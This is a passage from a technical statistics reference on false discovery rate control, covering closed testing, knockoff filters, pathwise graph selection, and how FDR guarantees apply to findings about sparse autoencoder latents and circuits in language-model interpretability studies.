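Xu and colleagues applied the principle to six existing methods. The e-BH procedure in the table applies BH to the reciprocals of e-values. Su's procedure runs BH at a stricter level, about 0.02 for a target of 0.1, and needs positive dependence only among the true nulls. Adaptive BH estimates the share of true nulls and loosens the thresholds accordingly.

| Method | Required dependence | Can make more findings? | Offers a choice of lists? |
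|---|---|---|---|
| e-BH | any | yes | yes |
| BY | any | yes | yes |
| Su's procedure | positive, among true nulls | yes | yes |
| Knockoff filter | valid knockoffs | no | yes |
| BH | positive | no | only if it rejects every hypothesis |
| Adaptive BH | independence | no | no |

For the knockoff filter, any subset of the selected variables is permitted if its size is at least (1 + losses)/q, where losses is the number of variables whose knockoffs beat them by at least the filter's cutoff.

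The proof starts from the fact that a null variable is as likely to lose as to win, so the ratio of false wins to (1 + losses) has an expected value of at most 1. A subset's FDP can't exceed the number of false wins divided by the subset's size. If the size is at least (1 + losses)/q, the FDP is at most q times the ratio of false wins to (1 + losses), so its expected value is at most q.

If the filter selects 25 variables with no losses at a target of 0.1, the analyst may report any 10 or more of them. With one loss, the minimum rises to 20. A neighbourhood with fewer than 10 selected variables is never a permitted list at this target.

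Under the construction by Xu and colleagues, the analyst has no such freedom with BH. Unless BH rejects every hypothesis, the only permitted lists are the BH list and the empty list. With the four p-values and a target of 0.1, the BH list is A, B and C. The two strongest findings, A and B, are not a permitted list on their own, because that would require the set ABD to have an e-value of at least 10, and its e-value is 8.9.

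### Closed BH and the cost in power

*A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) builds closed BH from different e-values. Closed BH is valid under the same positive dependence as BH and never makes fewer findings. It gains power when some p-values are much smaller than BH requires, because these small p-values make it easier for larger ones to pass.

One example has seven hypotheses, a target of 0.1, and p-values of about 0.028, 0.028, 0.058, 0.058, 0.1, 0.187 and 0.2. BH rejects the first two hypotheses, and closed BH rejects the first six. The sixth has a p-value above the target. This can happen because the target limits the average error over the list, not the error of each finding.

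Closed BH offers very little choice of lists. Its non-empty permitted lists are all the same size and differ only by swapping hypotheses with similar p-values. In the example, the analyst can replace the sixth hypothesis with the seventh, but cannot report only the two BH findings, although these have the smallest p-values. Goeman calls this simultaneity "essentially negligible". Closed BH is better than BH for an analyst who wants the longest list, but it doesn't help one who wants to choose a neighbourhood after seeing the results.

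The next table shows the number of findings at a target of 0.1 in three data sets that both Goeman and Xu and colleagues analysed. The first is the heart-attack trial from Benjamini and Hochberg's paper.

| Data | Tests | BY | Closed BY | BH | Closed BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-attack trial | 15 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Breast-cancer genes | 4,919 | 779 | 866 | 1,728 | 1,856 |
| Leukaemia genes | 7,128 | 743 | 799 | 1,605 | 1,688 |

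Closed BY makes about half as many findings as BH in the gene data. Allowing the neighbourhood to be chosen after seeing the results accounts for only part of this loss, because closed BY is also valid under any dependence between the tests. Closed BH makes 5 to 7 per cent more findings than BH in the same data. It adds almost nothing when the list has fewer findings than the square root of the number of tests, which is about 45 for 2,000 tests.

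Checking whether a list is permitted can also be slow, because for an arbitrary set of e-values it can require going through every set of hypotheses. Xu and colleagues found shortcuts for e-BH, BY and Su's procedure. For closed BY, the time to find the largest permitted list still grows with the cube of the number of tests, so doubling that number makes the search take about eight times as long.

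Closed testing is usually the better option for a neighbourhood chosen after seeing the results, because it gives a bound for that exact neighbourhood, although the bound may be zero. Permitted lists are more useful for shortening a long list, for example when a laboratory can follow up only some of the findings.

### Choosing the error level afterwards

An analyst can also choose the subset freely and let the data determine its error level. Fischer and Sechidis (2025), in *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values*, do this for the knockoff filter. If an analyst picks some of the selected variables, the level for that subset is

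(1 + losses) / size of the subset.

Four selected variables can therefore be reported at a level of 0.25 if there are no losses, and at 0.5 if there is one. Small neighbourhoods can then have a guarantee that the ordinary filter can't provide at 0.1.

Because the level now depends on the data, Fischer and Sechidis replace ordinary FDR control with a guarantee that the ratio of the FDP to the reported level has an expected value of at most 1. An FDP of 1 counts as 4 when the level is 0.25 and as 10 when it is 0.1, so errors at strict levels must be rarer. The guarantee doesn't mean that, on average, 25 per cent of the findings are false in studies that report a level of 0.25.

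Running BH at many levels and reporting the most favourable one doesn't give this guarantee. Suppose every null is true and the tests are independent. The smallest target at which BH makes any finding is then equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. All the findings are false, so the ratio is 1 divided by that target, and its expected value is infinite. An analyst makes this mistake by describing a study as controlled at 0.02 after seeing that its strongest finding survives at that level.

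Fischer and Sechidis tested their method in 2,000 simulated studies with three relevant variables and an initial target of 0.2. At that target, the ordinary filter selects either no variables or at least five, and it selected none in 1,490 studies. In those studies, the new method selected 3.27 variables on average and reported an average level of 0.313. In the other 510, it made the same selections as the ordinary filter but reported an average level of 0.178. The average FDP over all 2,000 studies was below 0.2 for both methods.

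## How can errors be controlled along chains of findings that start at one variable?

A neighbourhood that extends beyond a variable's direct links contains chains of findings. In the breast-cancer data, for example, Melikechi and colleagues highlight a path from tumour stage through ABL1 and G6PD to ERBB2, a cancer gene also called HER2. The path is real only if all three links are real. If each link independently has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the path has a 27 per cent chance of containing a false link. *Large-Scale Targeted Cause Discovery via Learning from Simulated Data* (2024) estimates the error rate for a variable d links from the target as roughly 1 − (1 − e)^d, where e is the error rate per link.

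A false first link makes every path through it false, even if all the later links are real. Suppose a procedure reports five links to a target, one of them false, and then four real links from each of the five reported neighbours. Only one of the 25 reported links is missing from the true graph, but the four links beyond the false one don't belong to the target's neighbourhood, so the local FDP at radius 2 is 5/25, or 0.2. If the falsely linked variable is a hub with 20 further links instead of four, the local FDP is 21/41, or 0.51.

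### Pathwise feature selection step by step

To run pathwise feature selection, which drops paths that become too uncertain, the analyst chooses a maximum radius, a q-value threshold for each radius, and a limit on the sum of the q-values along a path. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Compute a q-value for the link between the target and every other variable.
2. Keep the links whose q-values are at or below the threshold for radius 1.
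3. Add up the q-values along the path from the target to each newly reached variable. If several paths of the same length lead there, use the smallest sum.
4. Treat each new variable whose sum is within the path limit as the next target, and repeat the search with the threshold for the next radius.
5. Stop at the maximum radius, or earlier if no new variable is within the path limit.

The software's documentation on PyPI, *Local graph estimation with pathwise feature selection*, gives example settings of 0.2 for the path limit and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for the thresholds at the three radii. A first link with a q-value of 0.05 leaves 0.15 for the rest of the path, enough for two more links with q-values of 0.08 and 0.06. A first link with a q-value of 0.18 passes its own threshold but leaves only 0.02, so the path continues only if the next link has very strong evidence.

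Melikechi and colleagues illustrate this with 200 simulated samples of 100 variables and a path limit of 0.4. Within radius 3 of the target, the procedure found 21 real links and three false ones. Two of the false links connected directly to the target, each with a q-value of 0.31. That left 0.09 of the limit for further links on each path, and the procedure extended neither path.

The search can also be fast because it visits only part of the graph. In the breast-cancer data, it estimated the neighbourhoods of 88 of the 10,744 variables in about 50 minutes, while GFCSL took more than five hours to estimate the whole graph.

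### q-values from random half-samples

Pathwise selection can use q-values from any FDR method. Melikechi and colleagues use the method from *Integrated path stability selection* (Melikechi and Miller, 2024). It randomly draws two non-overlapping halves of the data, runs a selection algorithm such as the lasso on each, and repeats this 50 or 100 times.

The algorithm should select a real neighbour in most of the halves, but it should rarely select a null variable in both halves of a pair. Suppose it selects 10 of 200 variables in each half, and is no more likely to select a null variable than an average variable. It then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of selecting a given null variable in one half, and at most a 1 in 400 chance of selecting it in both, because the halves share no data.

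A variable that the algorithm selects in a share x of the half-samples gets a score of (2x − 1)³, or zero if x is below one half. The method averages this score over a range of settings for how selective the algorithm is. Melikechi and Miller proved that if we keep every variable whose average score is at least t, the expected number of false findings is at most a constant divided by t. The constant depends on how many variables the algorithm selects, and is about 0.05 with the default range of settings.

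Dividing this bound by the number of variables kept gives an estimated FDR. A variable's q-value is the lowest estimate at its rank or any later rank. The next table shows the calculation for four variables, assuming x is the same at every setting.

| Rank | Share of half-samples | Score | 0.05 ÷ score | Divided by rank | q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.729 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.049 |
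| 2 | 0.90 | 0.512 | 0.098 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.216 | 0.231 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.027 | 1.852 | 0.463 | 0.463 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the first three variables become neighbours.

The bound on expected false findings assumes that, for one, two and three pairs of halves, the algorithm is no more likely to select a null variable in all of them than if it picked variables at random in each half. Different pairs reuse the same data, so a chance pattern that leads the algorithm to select a null variable in one pair will often do the same in the next. The assumption therefore generally requires the algorithm to select null variables less often than the average variable, which is plausible when it selects the real ones very often.

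Converting expected false findings to q-values is an approximation. It replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages, and the average number of findings with the number in this data set. *Nonparametric IPSS* (Melikechi, Dunson and Miller, 2024) extends the method to decision trees, describes its FDR control as approximate, and justifies the approximation for data with many variables. Around a target with only three or four neighbours, the number of findings can vary a lot between data sets, so the q-values are rough.

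### The path theorem

*Local Graph Estimation*, the preprint of the pathwise selection paper, contains the proof that the q-values along a path can be added. Let q₁, q₂, …, qᵣ be the q-values of a path's links, each computed from the end nearer the target. If the tests along the path are independent and the usual assumptions behind q-values hold, then

chance that a selected path is not in the true graph ≤ q₁ + q₂ + … + qᵣ.

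The proof by Melikechi, Dunson and colleagues (2025), in *Local Graph Estimation*, has three steps:

1. A path is missing from the true graph exactly when at least one of its links is false.
2. Given that the procedure selected the path, the chance that at least one link is false is at most the sum of the chances for each link. This is the union bound, and it holds whether or not the links are independent.
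3. If the tests are independent, selecting the other links gives no information about this one. The chance that a link is false given the whole path is therefore the same as its chance given its own selection. The lowest value of that chance, over all thresholds the link would pass, is its q-value.

In the simulated example with 100 variables, the procedure selected a path through variables 1, 2, 78 and 90, and its three q-values add up to 0.26. By the theorem, the chance that the path isn't in the true graph is therefore at most 26 per cent. Under independence, this union bound is only slightly higher than the exact chance, which is between 24 and 26 per cent regardless of how the 0.26 is divided among the three links.

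This chance is an average over paths whose links all have evidence at least as strong. A path whose links barely pass their thresholds has a higher chance of including a false link. The fifth finding in the first table of this reference had an estimated q-value of 0.09, but about a one in six chance of being false. Three such links would give a path bound of 0.27, but the chance that at least one was false would be about 0.42.

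The software's default rule can also make the sum smaller than the theorem allows. When the search has tested a link from both ends, the default uses the lower of the two q-values, while the theorem uses the one from the end nearer the target. If the q-value is 0.15 from the nearer end and 0.03 from the farther end, the default adds only 0.03. Melikechi and colleagues describe a more conservative "forward" rule that would add 0.15.

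### Dependent tests and shared links

Independence along a path is a strong assumption, because consecutive tests share a variable and usually the same samples. Melikechi and colleagues acknowledge that error control may fail if selecting one link affects the apparent evidence for another.

For example, suppose a procedure selects 100 first links with an error rate of 10 per cent, so 90 are real and 10 are false. It then finds a particular kind of second link after 20 per cent of the real links and 80 per cent of the false ones. The rate is higher after the false links because the measurement error that produced them also affects the next test. This gives 18 paths with a real first link and eight with a false one, so about 31 per cent of the paths start with a false link, although the q-value for that link is 0.1. The union bound still holds here, but the third step of the proof doesn't.

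The simulations don't show how much this matters in practice, because they measure the share of false links within each radius rather than the share of false paths.

The theorem also covers only one path at a time. If ten paths share a first link with a q-value of 0.1 and each has its own second link at 0.01, the bound for each path is 0.11, but there could be a 10 per cent chance that all ten are false together. For a fixed set of links with independent tests, the same argument bounds the chance of any false link by the sum of all their q-values. This bound is useless once the sum reaches 1, and 24 links with an average q-value of 0.05 already add up to 1.2. An analyst who looks through the paths and reports the most striking one also needs a guarantee that accounts for that choice, as closed testing does.

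### Thresholds and samples in real studies

Melikechi and colleagues say that no choice of thresholds is correct in general, because the right choice depends on how much uncertainty the analyst will accept. They suggest starting with a lenient threshold at radius 1, tightening it until the neighbourhood is sparse enough, and then doing the same at radius 2. This is a sensible way to get a readable graph, but the theorem doesn't account for thresholds that are adjusted in response to the results.

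In the county cancer study, Melikechi and colleagues used a neighbourhood threshold of 0.008 for most variables, but raised it to 0.04 for cancer incidence, 0.011 for poverty, and 0.01 for smoking and for the Hispanic share of the population. They based these changes on prior relevance or on "notable patterns observed during analysis". The changes may not matter much, because even with the raised thresholds, the sum along a two-link path from incidence can't exceed 0.051.

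A bigger concern is that q-values that small may be inaccurate, because the half-sample method assumes independent samples. Neighbouring counties often have similar pollution and poverty, and some of the environmental data were interpolated from nearby places to fill gaps. A chance pattern across one region can then appear in both halves of every split, and the algorithm will keep selecting the same null variable.

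The problem is probably worse in their study of Alzheimer's disease, which looked for genes linked to disease status in individual brain cells. The largest of its three data sets has 2,171 cells, but they come from only six people with the disease and six without. Random halves of the cells will usually contain cells from the same 12 people. If a gene happens to be more active in one group of six, the algorithm can select it repeatedly and give it a low q-value even if the gene has nothing to do with the disease.

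In the breast-cancer study, the path limit was 1, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. Only the neighbourhood thresholds restricted the graph. The threshold was 0.25 for links found from the three clinical variables. Farther along the paths, it was 0.035 for links between different kinds of measurement, such as a gene and a protein. For links between measurements of the same kind, it was 0.025 at the second step and 0.0175 at the third.

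If its assumptions hold, the theorem still applies to each path's own sum. A path of three links from a clinical variable into the molecular data could have a sum of up to 0.32. The path from tumour type through stage to survival uses the threshold of 0.25 twice, so its sum could be as high as 0.5.

### Other sources of q-values

Melikechi and colleagues also ran pathwise selection with q-values from BH, BY and three versions of the knockoff filter. They used the same five simulated designs and kept both the path limit and the radius 1 threshold at 0.2. The next table gives the share of the target's real links that each method found, followed by its local FDR, both at radius 1.

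| Source of q-values | Sparse linear, 100 samples | Sparse nonlinear, 100 samples | Dense linear, 100 samples | Dense linear, 500 samples | Dense nonlinear, 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-samples | 0.85, 0.16 | 0.83, 0.19 | 0.43, 0.19 | 0.87, 0.12 | 0.76, 0.11 |
| Knockoffs, linear model | 0.47, 0.29 | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.40, 0.34 | 0.35, 0.06 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Knockoffs, lasso | 0.43, 0.25 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.41, 0.37 | 0.31, 0.06 | 0.00, 0.00 |
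| Knockoffs, random forest | 0.33, 0.46 | 0.13, 0.11 | 0.15, 0.34 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| BH | 0.97, 0.96 | 0.01, 0.13 | 0.93, 0.88 | 0.57, 0.19 | 0.00, 0.17 |
| BY | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.00, 0.03 | 0.82, 0.85 | 0.26, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.03 |

The worst results come from BH and BY in the linear designs with 100 samples, which are too few to adjust for the other variables. In the sparse linear design, BH's local FDR rose from 0.96 at radius 1 to between 0.97 and 0.99 at larger radii. Without adjustment, the null hypothesis is that a variable has no association with the target. For the graph, the null should instead be that the variable adds no information about the target once the others are known.

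BH is therefore right to reject the null of no association even for variables with only an indirect link to the target variable. Judging by the figures in the table, it reported roughly a hundred links to a variable that has only four direct ones. A stricter correction barely helps, because most of the findings are real associations but not direct links. BY divides the target FDR by about 5.9 for 199 tests, and 94 per cent of the links it reported were still false. The path limit doesn't help either, because a strong indirect association has a q-value close to zero and adds almost nothing to the sum.

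With 500 samples, ordinary regression can adjust for all the other variables, and BH works much better. Its local FDR at radius 1 in the dense linear design was 0.19, close to the 0.18 implied by its guarantee when 179 of the 199 nulls are true. At radius 2 it rose to 0.26, even though the threshold for second links was only 0.1. Error rates of 0.19 and 0.1 on consecutive links would combine to about 0.27, so false first links may account for most of the rise. At radius 3 the local FDR fell to 0.16. The true neighbourhood at that radius contains about three-quarters of the graph's real links, which means that many real links beyond a false first link count as correct.

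At a target FDR of 0.2, the knockoff filter selects either no variables or at least five, so any selection around a variable with only four real neighbours includes at least one false one. The joint distribution of 200 variables is also hard to estimate from 100 samples, which may be why the local FDR in the linear designs was above 0.2 with 100 samples and at most 0.06 with 500.

### Chains of causes

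The same problem arises in causal graphs, whose links have directions. The PC algorithm, a standard method for estimating such graphs, removes the link between two variables when a test finds no association between them after adjusting for others. *Estimating and Controlling the False Discovery Rate of the PC Algorithm* (Strobl and Spirtes, 2016) derives an upper bound on the p-value of each link and applies BY to those bounds.

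*Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) proves that a new version of the PC algorithm controls the FDR with a finite number of samples when relationships are linear and the data are normally distributed. Its error measure penalises wrong directions as well as false links. Both methods control errors over the whole graph, so a chain of causes leading to one variable can still have a much higher error rate than the graph as a whole.

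An analyst who only needs to know whether a distant variable affects the target doesn't have to follow links. *Large-Scale Targeted Cause Discovery via Learning from Simulated Data* presents a method that predicts directly whether one variable causes another, however many steps lie between them. Its error rate stayed stable as the distance grew, while error rates rose for methods that estimate the graph first. The direct approach doesn't show which variables carry the effect, so it can't replace tracing the path when the claim is about a mechanism.

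## Which findings does the guarantee cover in interpretability studies?

An FDR target applies to a whole family of hypotheses, so two studies that each report 100 latents at the same target can support quite different claims. Most interpretability studies that run many tests follow one of four designs.

| Design | What a target of 0.1 covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Many features against one behaviour label | The features linked to that label | A narrower behaviour within the label, or a cluster of similar features |
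| Many features against many labels, pooled | All the feature–label findings together | The findings on one label or one feature |
| Links between features in a circuit | All the reported links together | The links around one feature, or the paths to one output |
| Input features, averaged over many examples | The inputs that matter on average | One group of examples, or a single example |

### One label or many?

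When researchers test many features against a single label, global control is also local control around that label, because the label is the target variable and the family consists of all the possible links to it. In the earlier comparison of 16,000 latents on honest and deceptive answers, a valid BH analysis at 0.1 therefore keeps the FDR among the "deception latents" at or below 0.1.

Pooling the tests for several labels removes this protection. Suppose the study tests the same latents against 20 behaviours, which makes 320,000 hypotheses, and BH at 0.1 returns 2,000 findings, 200 of them false. Each behaviour has 100 findings on average, so the 200 false ones could include every finding on two behaviours. Running BH separately for each behaviour restores the protection, but it doesn't control the false discovery rate among the findings on one latent, which matters to a researcher who wants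 to describe what that latent does.

The same applies to probes. In the earlier example of fifty grammatical properties at forty layers, each property accounts for 40 of the 2,000 tests. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a chance success at one layer will often recur at the next, and a single property can have many false findings.

Even when a study tests a single label, the guarantee doesn't cover narrower behaviours within it. Suppose nine-tenths of the deceptive answers are factual lies and one-tenth are flattery. A latent that responds only to factual lies is more active on deceptive answers than on honest ones, so it is a true finding for deception. The study could return 100 such latents without any being false, even though none is linked to flattery. To make a claim about flattery, the researchers would need to compare flattering answers with honest ones and treat those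 tests as a separate family.

A cluster of similar latents is different, because the study did test each of them against the label. But every finding in a small enough cluster can be false, just as with the findings on a single gene.

### The knockoff filter step by step

Knockoffs offer a way to test latents against a label without p-values. The null hypothesis for a latent is that it adds no information about the label once all the other latents are known. The filter has four steps:

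1. Make a knockoff of every latent, using the distribution of the latents and ignoring the labels.
2. Fit one model that predicts the label from the latents and their knockoffs together.
3. Score each latent by its importance in the model minus the importance of its knockoff. A positive score is a win and a negative score is a loss.
4. Use the lowest cutoff at which (1 + losses)/wins is within the target, counting only scores at least as large as the cutoff in either direction. Select the latents that win by at least that much.

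Suppose twelve latents have scores of 2.1, 1.9, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2, 1.0, −0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and −0.4, and the target is 0.2.

| Cutoff | Wins | Losses | (1 + losses)/wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 2 | 0.30 |

The lowest cutoff that meets the target is 0.5, so the filter selects ten latents, even though the ratio is too high at 0.7 and 0.9. BH can likewise accept a hypothesis that misses its own threshold.

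The number of losses can be used to estimate the number of false wins because swapping a null latent with its knockoff would not change the distribution of the data. As Fischer and Sechidis explain, the signs of the null scores therefore behave like independent fair coin flips, whatever the sizes of the scores. The filter adds one to the number of losses to keep the FDR within the target in finite samples, and statisticians call this version knockoff+.

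The filter needs an accurate model of how the latents are distributed, but not of how they predict the label.

### 129 latents for film-review sentiment

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoff+ to the latents of an SAE trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The SAE has 32,768 latents. Enkhbayar recorded their activity on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative, and kept the 512 latents with the highest average activity. Reducing the number of latents was necessary because the method must estimate the correlations between them, which requires more sentences than latents.

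Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution that approximately matched the latents' averages and correlations. A logistic regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero then predicted the label from all 512 latents and their knockoffs. Each latent's score was the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's.

The scores ranged from −0.445 to 1.553. At a target of 0.1, the cutoff was 0.158, and the filter selected 129 latents, or 25 per cent of those tested. The highest-scoring latent was active on 74 per cent of the sentences, and the third-highest on only 5 per cent.

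Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the most active latents carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. Enkhbayar also suggests researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives".

### What the target allows among the 129

The target doesn't support that sentence, because it limits the FDP only on average. The published figures allow a more exact estimate. With 129 wins, the ratio is within 0.1 only if there are at most 11 losses, and with fewer than 11 the filter could have lowered its cutoff further. Assuming no ties, exactly 11 latents must therefore have lost by 0.158 or more, so the filter's estimate is 12 false latents out of 129, or 9.3 per cent.

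The true number could easily be higher. If nearly all the losing latents are null, the number of false latents in a list with 11 losses behaves roughly like the number of wins when we flip a fair coin until the twelfth loss. That number averages 12, with a standard deviation of about 5, so 17 false latents, or 13 per cent of the list, would not be unusual.

A dozen false latents are enough to make up a whole cluster, such as all the selected latents that respond to words about acting. The losses can help to judge such a cluster, because if its latents were all null, a dozen large wins should come with about a dozen large losses among similar latents. Twelve null latents chosen in advance would all win with a probability of 1 in 4,096. The paper lists only the ten highest scores and the five lowest, so a reader would have to rerun the released code to compare the wins with the losses.

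Applying the filter to the cluster alone would give a formal guarantee, but at the 0.1 level the filter selects either at least ten latents or none, so it can't select any from a cluster of eight, even if all eight are real. A reader also can't pick a cluster from the published list and assume the 0.1 guarantee still holds, because a subset chosen afterwards keeps that guarantee only if it contains at least 120 of the 129 latents.

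### The latents that the filter did not select

The paper's figures suggest that some of the 383 unselected latents matter, although Enkhbayar describes them as noise or spurious correlations. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive, so at most 180 latents scored below their knockoffs. Null latents score below their knockoffs about as often as above, so they should account for no more than about 180 of the positive scores. That leaves roughly 150 relevant latents, give or take 20. If 12 of the 129 selected latents are false, only about 117 relevant ones were selected, and the filter probably missed about 30 others.

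The filter can also miss latents that are similar to each other. If two latents carry the same information about sentiment, neither adds much once the other is known, so the filter may select only one or neither.

Enkhbayar interprets the most negative scores as a sign that those latents are "actively misleading". But the method should produce such scores even when no latent is misleading, because null latents get negative scores half the time.

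The remaining 32,256 latents were not part of the family. Selecting latents by activity doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't bias the test, but it may favour uninformative latents. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) found that ranking SAE latents by how often they fire selects those that are always on. Every "most interpretable" latent this ranking returned had "the" as its top token. Enkhbayar ranked by average activity, a related measure, and seven of the ten highest-scoring latents fire on more than half of the sentences. Latents for a rare behaviour, such as sarcasm, have low average activity and are likely to fall outside the family.

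### Does the guarantee hold for these latents?

The biggest doubt concerns the normal distribution from which the knockoffs are drawn. An SAE latent is zero on most inputs and never negative. The third-highest-scoring latent is exactly zero on about 95 per cent of the sentences, whereas a knockoff drawn from a normal distribution is almost never exactly zero and can be negative. These differences make the latent easy to tell from its knockoff, so swapping the two would change the distribution of the data, and the probability that a null latent scores higher than its knockoff may not be one half.

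According to the paper's abstract, the guarantee relies on a normal approximation, but according to its list of contributions, the method makes no assumptions about normality. A partial check would be to shuffle the labels, which makes every latent null, and see whether wins and losses are then equally common.

Fischer and Sechidis also warn that the selection can depend heavily on the random draw of the knockoffs. Some later procedures combine several draws to reduce this dependence. Enkhbayar used a single random seed, so we can't tell how many of the 129 latents would be selected again with a second draw.

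The other evidence in the paper is weaker than it looks. The average score of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average size of the rejected scores, and Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages measured in standard deviations, was 1.79. But the filter selects latents because their scores are high, so the groups must differ. If we drew 512 scores from a normal distribution centred on zero and picked the top quarter, the ratio would be about 2 and Cohen's d about 2.7. The classifier's accuracy of 77 per cent was measured on the sentences Enkhbayar used to train it, so it doesn't show how well the latents would predict sentiment in new reviews.

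The signs of the scores are better evidence that at least some latents carry information about sentiment. If every latent were null, we would expect at most about 256 wins, with a standard deviation of 11, but there were 332. This conclusion depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the latents.

### Separate families for eleven tasks

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used families of tests that suit claims about individual behaviours. They studied eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital or subtracting two numbers, in four language models. For each task, they tested whether a latent's average activity helps predict the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. They ran BH at 0.05 on each task separately.

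In Gemma-2-9B, the procedure selected 39 of the 648 latents that were active enough to test for the task of naming a country's main language. The target is compatible with about two of those 39 selections being false. Across all eleven tasks, the procedure made 481 selections in this model, involving 287 different latents. The guarantee applies to the list of latents selected for each task, so it doesn't extend to the list of tasks for which a particular latent was selected.

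Llama-3.1-8B had only 24 selections across the same eleven tasks. If no latent mattered for any task and the tasks were independent, separate analyses at 0.05 would still select something for at least one task in 43 per cent of studies. A few such false selections would be a noticeable share of the 24.

Later in the paper, Guo and colleagues pooled all the tasks within each model. Each test compared the change in output that a simple probe implies for a latent with the estimated effect of changing the model's activations along that latent. In Gemma-2-9B, 110 of 457 comparisons showed a difference at a target false discovery rate of 0.05. About five or six of those findings could be false, so if a task has only five findings, all of them could be false.

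The p-values for these comparisons may also be too small. When Guo and colleagues simulated sparse activations, their 95 per cent intervals for one component of the difference contained the true value only 82 to 84 per cent of the time.

### Pooling models instead of behaviours

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) investigates whether sycophancy and lying share a circuit, a small set of components and links that carries out a task. The study applied three interventions to each of six models and ran BH over all 18 results. It reports a q-value for each combination, and 14 are below 0.05.

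Reporting every result lets a reader check what the pooled analysis implies for one model. For Qwen3-8B, only one of the three interventions has a q-value below 0.05, at 0.023. It ranks fourteenth of 18, so its p-value must have been about 0.018. A separate BH analysis of the model's three results would require a p-value of at most 0.05/3, or about 0.0167, for a single finding, so this one would narrowly fail. It passes in the pooled analysis because 13 results from the other models have smaller p-values.

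### Tests of circuits and their links

Studies of links between features have especially large families of tests and small neighbourhoods. The 129 sentiment latents would form 8,256 pairs, and each latent would belong to only 128 of them, or 1.6 per cent. As Melikechi and colleagues showed for other kinds of graphs, the links around one variable can be false even when most of the graph is correct.

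*Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) tests 6,320 directed links among 80 biological neurons, using the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction at a target of 0.10. For that many tests, the correction divides the target by about 9.3, but it still doesn't control the false discovery rate for each neuron separately. The average neuron takes part in 2.5 per cent of the reported links, so all of its reported links could be false without exceeding the global target.

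Tests of language-model circuits usually start from one behaviour, so the family of tests is local. But what an error means depends on the null hypothesis. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested whether six published circuits contain unnecessary links. They removed each link in turn and compared the change in the circuit's performance with the effect of removing links they had added at random.

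In this test, the null hypothesis is that the link matters, and a finding is a link that appears unnecessary. Shi and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction over the links of each circuit, which limits the chance of wrongly calling any link unnecessary. The correction does not limit how many unnecessary links remain in the circuit. A stricter correction makes it easier for a circuit to pass, because calling a link unnecessary then takes stronger evidence.

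Two artificial circuits that were correct by construction passed this test and two others. Of the four circuits found in trained models, two passed the test for unnecessary links. For two of the circuits, removing a fifth of the links barely affected how well the circuit approximated the model.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) instead attaches a confidence interval to a single claim about a circuit. The interval stays valid even if the analyst checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look convincing. Asiaee tried the method on GPT-2 Small, using a task in which the model must work out which of two people receives an object. The test runs the model on a corrupted prompt, restores the activity of selected attention heads from the original prompt, and measures how much of the original behaviour returns.

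A circuit of 13 heads restored 97 per cent of the behaviour on average, and 102 runs were enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true average was at least 90 per cent. This guarantee covers the circuit as a whole and gives little information about each head. A circuit with only three of the heads restored 96 per cent, so a high score for all 13 doesn't show that the other ten are needed.

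The confidence level also applies to only one claim at a time. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and if researchers computed a separate 95 per cent interval for each, about seven intervals on average could miss the true value. Asiaee recommends a Bonferroni correction when researchers scan many components, and names FDR control with e-values as the next step.

Many circuit searches choose links by the size of their effect and set no error rate. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia models by repeatedly removing the links with the smallest measured effect. Repeated searches returned different links, but the circuits appeared to perform the same computation. In the four larger models, a core of links shared by most circuits kept at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

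Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the links that appear in most runs. This removes unstable links, but it doesn't estimate what share of the remaining links is false. If several sets of links work equally well, researchers must decide what would make a link false before they can set an FDR target.

### Input features averaged over examples

Error control has a longer history in methods for selecting a network's input features. DeepPINK, which Lu, Fan and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a neural network to compare each input with its knockoff. *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) continues this line of work. *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (2025) instead splits the sample and combines measurements of how sensitive the network's output is to each input. Its guarantee is approximate, improves as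 the sample grows, and applies to many kinds of network, including those with attention, which language models use.

These methods usually test which inputs matter across the whole data set. In the earlier example of 2,000 words in medical records, a finding would mean that a word affects the model's diagnoses on average. The word might matter only for children, so most of the words on an accurate list could be irrelevant to adults. Showing which words matter for one group of patients requires tests on that group.

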